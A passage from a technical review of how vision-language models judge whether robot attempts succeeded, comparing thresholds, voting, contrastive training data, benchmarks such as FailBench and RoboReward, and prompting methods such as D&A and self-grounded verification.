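The difference in success rates probably explains part of this. Successes made up 41% of the SO-101 recordings and 57% of the others. By the odds calculation above, that difference alone would make the probabilities up to 16 percentage points too low. The effect is largest for mid-range scores and almost vanishes near 0 and 1, so it is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Chen suggests choosing the threshold using labelled recordings from the new setting.

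### Thresholds in robot training

Guo and colleagues used a threshold to filter training data for a real robot arm. To avoid running the robot thousands of times, they trained a world model, which generates video of what the cameras would show if the robot carried out a given series of actions. They also needed a reward model to judge whether each generated attempt succeeded. The unmodified Qwen3-VL-4B was not accurate enough, so they fine-tuned it on real attempts labelled as successes or failures. The fine-tuned model judged 16 frames from each generated attempt, and they added only attempts with a "yes" probability above 0.8 to the training set.

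They checked the rule on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand. When the reward model answered "yes" or "no" directly, the results were:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes | 15 | 7 |
| 18 failures | 8 | 10 |

Guo and colleagues report that the 0.8 threshold substantially reduced false acceptances. But the direct answers accepted 44% of failures and rejected 32% of successes. A higher threshold can't recover the seven rejected successes, because an attempt with a "yes" probability above 0.8 would already have received a direct "yes". The sample is also too small to show that a filter is strict. Even if a threshold stopped all 18 failures, the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 15%.

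After two rounds of training, the robot's average success rate on five tasks rose from 46% to 87%. Training on only the real successful attempts raised it to 75%, so adding the filtered imaginary attempts helped. The researchers varied the amount of training data but not the threshold, so the result doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

Imagined attempts also introduce an error that no threshold on the verdict can catch, because the world model may show a success where the real robot would have failed. In one test, a world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations did this for 11 of 20 failed interactions. Adding the policy's own attempts, including its failures, to the training data reduced the number to one.

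Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, also trained policies on imagined attempts and compared two strict acceptance rules. With Robometer, they accepted an attempt when its success probability reached 0.85. With Qwen3-VL, they sampled five answers and accepted the attempt if at least four were "success". They tested both rules on several groups of tasks, using about 10,000 robot simulator recordings per group. Precision in the table is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded.

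| Tasks | Qwen3-VL: precision | Qwen3-VL: success recall | Robometer: precision | Robometer: success recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| New goals | 61.1% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |

A high threshold made Robometer reject more attempts on the new goals, including 91% of the successes, but nearly three-quarters of the attempts it accepted were failures. If half the attempts had succeeded, these figures would mean that it accepted 23% of the failures and 9% of the successes.

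The effect on training was less clear. The policy started at 52.2% on the new goals and reached 61.8% with Robometer's rewards in one world model, but only 53.2% in another. Precision on recordings of real simulator runs therefore did not reliably predict how much a policy would learn from runs generated by a world model.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small success classifier on ten demonstrations per group of tasks. A threshold of 0.9 looked right on those demonstrations but rejected nearly every new attempt, so they lowered it to 0.5. With the lower threshold and a world model that had not been trained on the target tasks, training on the classifier's rewards reduced the policy's success rate on all four groups, from an average of 43% to 32%. They had no good way to choose either threshold from ten successful demonstrations.

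### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that limits one kind of error. Huang and colleagues used a version of it in BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), a reward designed to reduce false acceptances. They collected the similarity scores of recordings that fulfilled their instructions and set the threshold so that a chosen share, such as 90%, would pass. An agent receives a reward of 1 the first time its score crosses the threshold and nothing for crossing it again. BiMI also subtracts a penalty based on how often the agent's recent attempts triggered the same reward, since a reward that arrives constantly probably reflects something other than success.

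This guarantee limits false rejections but not false acceptances, because the researchers set the threshold using successes alone, and any number of failures could score above it. The table shows the effect on one of the two reward models they tested. Each game has its own scoring scale.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own rewards only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
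| With similarity scores added | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With a one-time reward above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |

The threshold helped greatly in Minigrid, a game of navigation and simple object handling, but hardly at all in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent did much better without a detector than with any version of one. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of giving each reward only once.

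Monitors that watch a policy as it runs often use similar methods. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, most of these monitors set a conformal threshold from successful runs alone, so they need no examples of failure. Their calibration gets worse when the lighting, the objects or the instruction's wording changes.

A developer who wants to limit false acceptances can apply the same idea to failures. Suppose the developer has 19 labelled failures and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. A new failure from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it scores above the threshold is at most 1 in 20. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 failures, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. The developer can't tell from the limit how many successes will pass. The limit also stops holding if the new failures differ from the old ones, as they will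 when a policy learns from the detector's rewards.

### When most scores are the same

Calibration can also fail because the scores contain too little information. Andrade and colleagues had a judge of software agents score its confidence in each attempt on VisualWebArena's simulated websites, and 74% of the attempts scored 0.9 or more. They then fitted Platt scaling to 605 labelled attempts and tested it on the rest.

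Platt scaling moved the scores for that whole group to between 0.5 and 0.6. This matched the group's actual success rate of a little over half, but the scores still didn't separate its successes from its failures. Failure recall rose only from 37% to 40%, and AUROC stayed at 0.65. A developer who needed a probability of 0.8 under the cost rule above would have had to reject the entire group.

Andrade and colleagues got better results when they estimated the probability by asking for eight separate verdicts on each attempt and counting the successes.

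| Method | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 92% | 41% |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 93% | 40% |
| Share of eight verdicts, with Platt scaling | 77% | 68% |
| The same, with the threshold left at 0.5 | 86% | 57% |
| One verdict with the self-grounded method | 84% | 71% |

A majority vote treats five "successes" out of eight the same as eight out of eight. The calibrated version distinguishes them, so it catches more failures from the same answers. But it needs eight verdicts per attempt and hundreds of labelled attempts from the same websites, while the self-grounded method did better with one verdict and no labels.

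None of these attempts came from robots, but in Chen's tests GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities ranked attempts by unfamiliar robots fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.862. Newer models therefore may not bunch their scores as badly, which a developer can check by plotting the scores before trying to calibrate them.

### Voting

Asking one model the same question several times gives a noisy estimate of its probability of answering "success", so taking a vote among the answers is another way of setting a threshold. The four-out-of-five rule that Wang and colleagues used accepts an attempt about half the time if each answer has a 69% chance of being "success", and 92% of the time if that chance is 90%. Asking again will therefore rarely help if the model is confidently wrong about a near miss.

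A vote among several detectors can correct individual errors only if the detectors make different ones. If three detectors were each right 73% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 82% of the time. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues found that a vote among the three strongest detectors reached only 78%, and 55% on contact-rich assembly. The vote cost about three times as much as using one detector.

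For a developer who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances, accepting an attempt only when all three detectors accept it may be more useful than a majority vote. All three were wrong on only 134 of FailBench's attempts. Even if all 134 were failures, the unanimous rule would accept at most 11% of the 1,176 failures, while Gemini 3 Flash alone accepts an estimated 37%. But the rule would also reject every success that any one detector rejects. Gemma-4-31B-it alone rejects an estimated 32% of successes, so the rule would accept at most about two-thirds of them. Navasardyan and colleagues tested only the majority vote, so these limits are inferred from their other figures.

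### Leaving doubtful attempts undecided

A detector can also pass doubtful attempts to a person, and the cost rule extends to this case. Suppose a false acceptance costs 4, a false rejection costs 1 and a human check costs 0.4. If *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeded, accepting has a lower expected cost than checking when 4 × (1 − *p*) < 0.4, so the detector should accept when *p* > 0.9. Rejecting has a lower expected cost than checking when *p* < 0.4. A person should review attempts with *p* between 0.4 and 0.9.

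Setting this range from the probabilities is probably more reliable than offering the model an "uncertain" option, because the judges of software agents rarely chose that option. The range matters for robot recordings because many are ambiguous, including about a third of the public clips in Chen's tests.

Doubtful attempts can be left out of training. When Qwen3-VL accepted an imagined attempt, Wang and colleagues had the world model generate the video again from the same actions but with different random noise. If Qwen3-VL rejected the second video, the attempt did not affect the policy. This raised the average success rate after training from 49.4% to 52.3% with one world model and from 54.5% to 57.1% with another. The method tests whether the imagined success resulted from chance in the video generation, so it can't be used on a recording of a real robot, which has only one version.

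Human reviewers can catch a false acceptance only if the detector's score is low enough to trigger a review. In the website test, the judge's original confidence was 0.9 or higher for more than half of the failed attempts. If people had reviewed only attempts scored between 0.4 and 0.9, they would have seen none of those failures.

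## Do contrastive checks help?

Contrastive checks help a detector tell one task from another, but there is much less evidence that they help it reject near misses. A contrastive check makes a model distinguish the right outcome from a close alternative. The alternative can come from changing the instruction, the video, when the video stops, or the text describing the goal.

| What changes | Example for "put the toy in the drawer" |
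|---|---|
| The instruction | The video shows the toy going into the drawer, but the instruction says "put the toy on the shelf" |
| The video | In one video the toy goes into the drawer, and in another it falls on the floor |
| The stopping point | One recording runs to the end, and another stops while the toy is in the air |
| The goal text | The model compares an image with "a toy in a drawer" and with "a toy and a drawer" |

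Developers mostly use these contrasts in training, to supply the examples of failure that robot datasets lack. The trained detector then usually judges one video against one instruction, as other detectors do.

### An early version with a neutral text

The last contrast in the table comes from the older reward models that score an image by the similarity between its embedding and a text's. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP in this way to train a simulated humanoid robot. One goal text was "a humanoid robot kneeling". Any picture of a humanoid robot matches part of that text, whether or not the robot kneels. The researchers therefore added a neutral text, "a humanoid robot", and an optional correction:

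reward = 1 − ½ |α**p** + (1 − α)**s** − **g**|²

Here **s**, **g** and **b** are the embeddings of the image, the goal text and the neutral text, all scaled to length 1. The point **p** is the closest one to **s** on the straight line through **b** and **g**, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine similarity. At α = 1, the reward depends only on the image's position along the line, which is 0 at the neutral text and 1 at the goal text:

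position = ½ + (**s** · **g** − **s** · **b**) / [2(1 − **g** · **b**)]

The corrected reward then depends on how much more the image resembles the goal text than the neutral one. Suppose the two texts have a similarity of 0.9. An image that scores 0.30 against the goal text and 0.28 against the neutral text has a position of 0.6. An image that scores 0.26 and 0.20 has a position of 0.8, so it gets a higher corrected reward even though it is less similar to the goal text.

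The humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly, including kneeling and the splits, but those runs used no neutral text. In a separate test on kneeling, using neutral text to correct the rewards brought them closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models. Rocamonde and colleagues did not show that this correction produced a better humanoid policy.

The robot never learned to cross its arms, and it put its hands on its hips in only 64% of attempts. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not tell these poses from ordinary standing. A neutral text would probably not have solved this, because "a humanoid robot" fits a robot with crossed arms and one with its arms at its sides equally well. A text describing the near miss might have worked better, but the researchers did not try one.

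### Turning successes into failures

Lee and colleagues built the training data for RoboReward by turning successful demonstrations into failures. Their main method, counterfactual relabelling, keeps the video but pairs it with an instruction that the robot did not fulfil. In their example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove. The video counts as partial progress for the instruction "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and as no progress for "clean the pot on the stove".

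The process has six steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instruction.
2. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second, along with the instruction, and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. From this description, GPT-5 mini plans four new instructions that the video fulfils to increasing degrees, but never completely.
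4. Qwen3-4B writes out the new instructions one at a time, each in fewer than 25 words.
5. GPT-5 mini checks them against the video and the scoring rubric. If the set is inconsistent, the process starts again.
6. Separately, a program clips the successful video at early, middle and late points and keeps the original instruction. GPT-5 mini checks the scores of these clips too.

The rubric has five levels and applies to the final state.

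| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed |
| 2 | There is a small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | The object is in the right place, but one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

These examples cover some failures much better than others. A relabelled video always shows a robot competently finishing something, so it trains the detector to compare the action with the instruction but contains no slipping objects or missed grasps. The planning prompt also forbids instructions about letting go of the object for scores 2 to 4. The constructed data can therefore show an object held above its target, like the toy over the drawer, mainly when a clip happens to stop at that moment.

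Clipping was essential. In the experiment described earlier, leaving out only the clips raised the four-billion-parameter model's average error from 0.845 to 1.075 points, slightly worse than the 1.032 before any robot training. Leaving out all the constructed failures raised it to 1.450. Lee and colleagues did not test clipping without relabelling, so the contribution of each method on its own is unclear.

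Training on constructed failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, the only part of the benchmark with natural failures. It helped on the rest, where every failure is constructed. The training data already included natural failures from RoboArena, which may have left little for the constructed ones to add there. But the experiment can't show whether the model learned to recognise failures in general or only the kinds the construction process produces.

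### A benchmark made by the same process

RoboReward-8B, the larger model, had the lowest error of the 22 models tested on the benchmark that Lee and colleagues released with it. Its error was 0.665, compared with 0.892 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they started from. Memmel and colleagues later reported a lower error, 0.63, for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

The benchmark gives natural failures little weight. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples, but the overall score is an average over 23 sources, so RoboArena counts for one twenty-third of it. Training reduced the larger model's error by 9% on RoboArena and by 26% on the other sources.

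The labels may also favour one of the models tested. GPT-5 mini planned the constructed failures and checked their scores, and it came second on the benchmark with an error of 0.691, well ahead of the larger GPT-5 at 0.811. A person reviewed every test example but could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while deciding whether to accept its label, which could have made them more likely to agree.

### Comparing two attempts

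Relabelling still requires a person or model to score each failure. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, avoided this by training their reward model on pairs of videos. It is hard to say whether a robot that dropped a toy halfway had made 30% or 50% progress, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better.

There are three kinds of video pairs. The first shows two attempts at the same instruction with different outcomes, such as a demonstration and a failure. The second shows two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them, and the video of the wrong task gets a progress score of zero throughout. The third pairs part of a demonstration with a version that runs backwards, either entirely or from some point on, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

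The model gives a probability *p* that the first video fulfils the instruction better. The penalty during training is −ln *p* if the first video is better and −ln(1 − *p*) if the second is. A model that gives the better video a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 receives 2.30. The researchers added this penalty to two others, for errors in estimating progress and in recognising success. They also reduced each video to eight frames so that the model couldn't use length as a clue to quality.

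The test measured how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The attempts came from robots and scenes at three institutions and were not in the training data. The ranking score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column is the average difference between the final rewards for successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

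| Training | Ranking score | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The best evidence that contrast helps is that Robometer's comparisons improved the ranking even without any recorded failures. Much of Robometer's advantage over RoboReward also came from the data. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward-4B.

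A good ranking does not guarantee good verdicts. A model learns from comparisons which of two attempts is better, but not where to draw the line between success and failure. Even with all the comparisons, successful attempts scored only 0.32 higher on average than failed ones. In Chen's tests, Robometer's verdicts were also much less reliable than its rankings.

Liang and colleagues also tested Robometer as a failure detector on 100 attempts, of which 70 had failed. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged attempts that had failed with the share of failures it flagged, was 0.81. RoboReward-4B scored 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. But a detector that called all 100 attempts failures would score about 0.82, if F1 is calculated for failures and over all the attempts together. The comparison is approximate because the published score is an average over seven tasks, but it shows that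 0.81 is not strong evidence that Robometer can tell failures from successes.

The comparisons helped in training a real robot. On a single-stage task, the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards and to 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which is surprising because relabelling should teach a model to reject such attempts. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

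### Matching videos to instructions

A confusion matrix of videos and instructions directly tests whether a model's reward depends on the instruction. Each row is a video, each column is an instruction, and each cell holds the reward for that pair. Rewards should be high only on the diagonal, where the video matches the instruction. Liang et al. and Memmel et al. both summarise the matrix by calculating the share of each column's total reward that falls on the diagonal and averaging it over the columns.

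With ten tasks, a model that ignored the instruction would score 10%. Small rewards for wrong videos also lower the score. A model that gave 0.9 to the correct video and 0.1 to each of the other nine would score only 50%, because the nine wrong videos together receive as much reward as the correct one.

Robometer had the clearest diagonal in the tests by Liang and colleagues. D&A, the method by Memmel and colleagues, only prompts an ordinary VLM, but it consistently gave no reward to the mismatched pairs in their tests, described earlier.

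However, most of the mismatched pairs are easy to reject. A model can give no reward to a video of towel folding under the instruction "put the toy in the drawer" and still accept a video of the toy being held above the drawer. To test for near misses, the matrix would need columns for instructions that differ from the right one in a single requirement.

Memmel and colleagues' benchmark of 54 robot attempts comes closer to this. In one failed attempt, the robot had to measure out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans and stopped at 14.8. Across the benchmark, the ranking score was 0.56 for Robometer, 0.43 for RoboReward and about 0.44 for Gemini 3 Flash with an ordinary prompt. Training on comparisons may therefore have helped Robometer, a small model, outperform the much more capable Gemini, while RoboReward, which was trained on relabelled videos, scored about the same as Gemini. The training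 data and the models also differed, so the result does not isolate the effect of the comparisons.

### Specialists against the models they started from

The strongest evidence against constructed failures comes from FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five detectors fine-tuned for robot failures with their general-purpose base models, using the same prompt, settings and images for each pair. All five detectors had lower balanced accuracy than their base models, though two of the differences are negligible.

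The last two columns separate sources with natural failures from those where people staged the failures or made them afterwards. Both columns are averages calculated from the published scores for each source, and they exclude the one source whose failures have no documented origin.

| Detector | Base model | Base model's score | Detector's score | Change on eight natural sources | Change on four constructed sources |
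|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 62.7% | −6 points | +11 points |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5% | 61.9% | −5 points | −4 points |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5% | 58.7% | −10 points | −5 points |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.5% | 51.4% | −3 points | −7 points |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 50.6% | 50.3% | 0 points | 0 points |

Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that constructed failures leave recognisable traces. For example, a clipped video may stop in the middle of a smooth movement, whereas a robot that has really failed often continues to the end of its routine. A detector that learned to detect the interrupted movement would do well on other clipped videos but badly in a laboratory. The researchers argue for this explanation but do not test it directly.

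Guardian's results best fit the pattern of larger gains on constructed failures than on natural ones. Its largest gain, from 56% to 85%, came on a set of constructed failures from its own developers, but it also gained 16 points on their set of natural failures. These two sets are the only sources in FailBench that consist of still images from the start and end of each attempt. Guardian was built to compare such images, so familiarity with the format could explain both gains. Without these two sets, Guardian still did better relative to its base model on constructed failures than on natural ones, but that difference depends heavily on one set of 60 clips.

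The explanation fits the other specialists less well. RoboReward lost about as much on constructed failures as on natural ones, and it tied its base model at 71% on the 100 clips from its own benchmark. RoboFAC-7B lost 15 points on staged failures from its own collection. A detector that had only learned the traces of its developers' method should have done better than its base model on those clips.

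For RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, the simplest explanation is that they learned to answer "failure" almost every time. The same bias may have affected RoboReward, which seems to reject most successes on FailBench. For RoboReward's training data, Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 original demonstrations from each source but often made several failures from each demonstration. Bridge, a collection of household tasks, supplied 3,826 training examples, so at most 31% of them can be full successes.

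RoboReward's two sets of results also measure different abilities, so the model could have become better at estimating progress without becoming better at recognising success. Suppose a video deserves a 1, and fine-tuning changes the model's score from 3 to 1. The error falls by two points, but the verdict is still "failure". FailBench leaves out RoboReward's examples with a score of 1, where such improvements might be largest. Navasardyan and colleagues also don't state how they converted RoboReward's five-level score into a yes or no. If only a 5 counted as success, every good attempt that received a 4 would become a false rejection.

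Fine-tuning can also damage the base model's abilities. When Chen trained RoboJev-27B without a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, it ranked attempts by unfamiliar robots less well. This damage can occur however the failures in the training data came about, so collecting more natural failures might not solve the problem.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that earlier training on comparisons can make failure data more useful. They fine-tuned both Robometer and an ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B on RoboFAC's recordings. The average gap between the final rewards for successes and failures was 0.30 for Robometer and less than 0.01 for Qwen. But they tested both models on recordings from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether Robometer would keep this advantage on other robots. FailBench did not include Robometer.

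### Asking about the near miss

A detector can also make a contrastive check when it judges an attempt. The simplest way is to compare early and late frames, as Du and colleagues' rule for the gears did. Such a rule would not reject an attempt that ends with a toy held above the drawer, because the scene has changed and the last clip may still look like a success.

Comparing frames can even make the result worse. GVL, an earlier reward method, shows a VLM the frames of a video in random order, so that the model has to judge each frame by its content instead of assuming that later frames are better. On the 54 attempts from Memmel and colleagues, GVL had a ranking score of 0.27, while the same model scored about 0.44 with an ordinary prompt. Shuffling removes the bias toward later frames, but it also removes the useful information that their order gives about what the robot did.

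A more direct check would be to ask the detector whether the attempt also fulfils a near-miss instruction. After asking whether the toy is in the drawer, the software could ask whether the gripper is still holding it, and accept the attempt only if the first answer is "yes" and the second is "no". None of the studies described above tests this. Wang and colleagues judged imagined attempts a second time, but they repeated the same question about a newly generated video, so this checks consistency without asking about a near miss.

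The second question must be worded so that a real success does not fulfil it. A toy inside the drawer is also near the drawer, so asking "is the toy near the drawer?" would make the detector reject successful attempts. Lee and colleagues faced the same problem when they generated instructions, so they told the model not to write any that the original task already implied.

Asking whether the gripper is still holding the toy could prevent many false acceptances. The earlier detector accepts 95% of toys inside the drawer and 80% of toys held above it. Suppose it answers "yes" to the new question for 5% of the successes and 70% of the near misses, and each "yes" leads to rejection. If the answers to the two questions are independent, the detector now accepts 24% of these near misses instead of 80%, and 90% of the successes instead of 95%. If its errors coincide as much as possible, it still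 accepts 30% of the near misses.

These figures assume that the model can usually detect when the gripper is holding the toy. The extra question seems most promising for errors like Gemma-4-31B-it's with the toy at the mouth of the drawer, where the model's output included the right question but no answer. It would probably help less with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which falsely reported that the toy monkey had been placed on the towel. A model that makes this kind of error is likely to answer that the gripper is empty.

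## Do stricter prompts, written success criteria and closer views help?

A model catches more failures when the prompt makes it state what success requires, but it usually also rejects a few more successful attempts. Showing the detector a close-up of the decisive part of the scene helps slightly on average but makes it worse on some tasks. Most of the evidence on prompts comes from software agents or measures only how well a model ranks attempts, so it is unclear how many of a robot detector's false acceptances these methods would prevent.

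### What a written criterion adds

Guo and colleagues, who trained a real robot arm partly on imagined attempts, wrote a success criterion for each of their five tasks.

| Instruction | Success criterion | Doubtful case it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stack block A on block B | Block B, not the table, supports block A, and the stack stays upright for a short time | A block that leans on the other, or a stack that topples |
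| Open the book cover | The cover passes a set angle and is still open at the end | A cover that falls shut again |
| Erase all marks | No clearly visible marks remain | A faint smear |
| Transfer some peanuts to the bowl | The bowl holds at least a minimum amount, and most of what the robot moved is inside it | A few peanuts in the bowl and the rest on the table |
| Draw a complete circle | One closed curve in the drawing area, whose ends meet or leave only a small gap | A circle that does not quite close |

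Some of these criteria are stricter than the instruction and others are looser. Read literally, "a complete circle" rules out any gap, but the criterion allows a small one. A criterion also affects what the camera has to record, since nobody can check that a stack stays upright if the recording stops as the gripper lets go. The criteria still don't specify some numbers, such as the angle of the book cover and the minimum amount of peanuts.

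Guo and colleagues used these criteria to define success, but they asked their reward model only whether the robot had completed the instruction. The model could have learned the criteria indirectly, because they fine-tuned it on attempts labelled as successes or failures. Their results therefore don't show how much including the criteria in the prompt helps a detector.

For "put the toy in the drawer", a criterion might require that in the last frame the whole toy is below the drawer's rim, the drawer supports it and the gripper is not touching it. A toy at the drawer's mouth would fail, and so would one held above the drawer. If something hides the toy, the right answer is "cannot tell". Such a criterion could help with errors like Gemma-4-31B-it's, where the output included the right question but no answer to it. It would do less for a model that reports an apple in an empty bowl, because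 that error doesn't come from an unclear criterion.

### Stating the requirements before seeing the attempt

A model can also write the criterion itself. In self-grounded verification, the method that Andrade and colleagues developed for judging software agents, the model works in two steps. It first receives the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. It then receives the whole attempt together with its own description, and gives a verdict. If *q* is the task, *s*₀ the opening screenshot, τ the whole attempt and *k* the description, the steps are:

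*k* = model(*q*, *s*₀)

verdict = model(*q*, τ, *k*)

An ordinary judge computes model(*q*, τ) directly. Separating the steps prevents the model from adapting its description to the attempt, which it hasn't seen yet. When the researchers asked for the description and the verdict in one answer, performance fell, and the models tended to fit the description to the attempt.

The table shows the effect on six of the 14 judges in their tests on websites and desktop programs.

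| Judge | Failure recall, ordinary | Failure recall, self-grounded | Success recall, ordinary | Success recall, self-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 70% | 93% | 89% |
| o1 | 62% | 73% | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65% | 73% | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

All 14 models caught more failures, with gains of 8 to 25 percentage points. Success recall fell by 1 to 6 points for 13 of them and rose only for o1. Out of 100 failures and 100 successes, GPT-4.1 mini would catch 25 more failures but wrongly reject four more successes. That is worthwhile for most purposes, but the model would still accept about a third of the failures with this method. Andrade and colleagues found that the remaining errors often came from the models' difficulty in combining visual and written information,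 which a better task description can't fix.

Some of the lost successes are disagreements about what should count as success. When a task was to buy the cheapest product of a given type, the benchmark's script accepted an agent that bought the first search result. The self-grounded judge rejected it because the agent had not checked that the product was the cheapest. A robot detector could make a similar but less defensible judgement. If its description calls for lifting the toy into the drawer, it might reject a robot that pushed the toy in from a shelf. For judging end states, asking the model what the finished scene looks like would probably be better than asking how people usually do the task.

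The robot version of the method is closer to this. The model receives the instruction and an image of the starting scene, and predicts how the scene should look at the current point in the attempt. It then compares its prediction with the current image and labels the attempt as successful, failed or still in progress. The researchers tested this version only in the tool-hang experiment described earlier, which measured how often the robot succeeded, not how often the judge was right. The gain of up to 25 points therefore applies to software agents, and the gain for robot detectors could be much smaller or larger.

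### Describing the video without knowing the task

D&A, the method that Memmel and colleagues built to counter confirmation bias, hides the instruction while the model describes the video. It has three steps:

1. The model sees the video and the instruction, and lists the objects in the scene, including those that have nothing to do with the task.
2. In a separate call, the model sees the video and the list but not the instruction. It describes the first and last frames, and then writes one description for each frame. The prompt warns that the robot may do things that make no sense, and forbids any guess about what it is trying to do.
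3. In another call, the model sees the instruction and the descriptions but no images. It writes down what the scene would look like if the task were completely finished, and gives each frame a progress score from 0% to 100%.

The prompt for the last step also forbids the model from renaming objects to fit the task. If the instruction mentions a banana and the descriptions mention only an ice cream cone, the robot gets no credit for moving the cone.

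In one failed attempt, the robot touched a light switch but did not flip it. The model wrote that the bulb had to be lit, which required a plugged-in cord and a switch in the "on" position. The score rose to 30% while the gripper was on the switch and ended at 0%.

The method is less suitable for rejecting near misses when the score measures how much of the task is done. The model correctly described the coffee-bean attempt that stopped at 14.8 grams as a failure, but it scored the later frames at 92%. An acceptance threshold of 90% would let this attempt through, even though it fails the written criterion. A separate yes-or-no answer for each requirement would avoid the problem.

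The researchers tested the parts of the method with Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same recordings from unfamiliar robots that Liang and colleagues used for Robometer. The ranking score is again Kendall's τ.

| Written criterion | Description without the instruction | List of objects | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.561 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.343 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.546 |
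| Yes | Yes | No | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

The written criterion helped in every comparison, raising the score by 0.075 to 0.114. Hiding the instruction helped only when the model had the list of objects, which kept the descriptions from omitting important objects. Without the list, the score dropped from 0.561 to 0.457, below the score with the ordinary prompt.

In their text, Memmel and colleagues report gains of 0.18 from the criterion and 0.26 from the whole method, but the scores in their table imply gains of 0.075 and 0.140. Both larger gains would fit a starting score of about 0.37 or 0.38 for the ordinary prompt, so they may come from a different run of that prompt. The gains from the table are safer to use because readers can check them against the individual scores.

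These are also results for ranking only, and the researchers do not report failure recall.

How much D&A helps depends on the underlying model. On the researchers' own benchmark of 54 attempts, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's ranking score from about 0.44 to 0.67. GPT-6 Astra gained less but reached a higher score, 0.79. With Gemini 4 Argon, D&A still helped on that benchmark but did no better than an ordinary prompt on the recordings from unfamiliar robots. The researchers suspect that Argon's training data included those recordings.

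Hiding the instruction cannot prevent every invented success, such as the drawer pull that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 described without being told the task. The last step of D&A can't correct such an error in a description, because the model no longer has the images. Memmel and colleagues also point out that some details, such as exact distances, are hard to put into words. If the description only places the toy "at the drawer", the model can't determine in the final step whether it is inside.

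D&A takes about 24 to 58 seconds and costs 1.5 to 6 cents per attempt with the four Gemini models that the researchers timed. That is practical for grading finished attempts but too slow to stop a robot mid-movement.

### Rewriting the prompt from demonstrations

Demo2Reward, by Gumbsch and colleagues, uses a few successful demonstrations (three for each simulated task and ten for the real robot) to find a better prompt. It cuts each demonstration off at every time step, which produces many clips of an unfinished task and some of a finished one. A person or the simulator supplies the correct label for each time step.

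A second VLM then acts as a prompt writer. It receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration, the detector's error rates and five clips that the detector judged wrongly. It explains what might be causing the mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The detector tries the new instruction on all the clips, and the software keeps it only if it gets a higher score:

score = failure recall + 0.01 × success recall

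The search repeats this 100 times. It finishes before the robot starts training, so the detector is no slower afterwards.

In the can task, the original instruction ended with "The robot must place the can into its corresponding container." Under the rewritten instruction, an attempt succeeds only if the can is "fully and stably seated inside a compartment of the container" and the arm and gripper are "stationary, disengaged from the can, and not in motion". The new wording therefore requires the gripper to have let go, a condition that a toy held above a drawer does not meet.

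However, the new wording also lost a requirement. In the original task, the can belongs in one of four containers, but the rewritten instruction accepts any compartment. The demonstrations could not show that this requirement was missing, because every one ended with the can in the right place. A demonstration that stops early shows an unfinished task but never a wrong object or destination, so nothing in the search favors keeping those requirements.

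The table shows the detector's verdicts on the clips before and after the search, for the four tasks with published rates.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before | Unfinished clips accepted, after | Finished clips accepted, before | Finished clips accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
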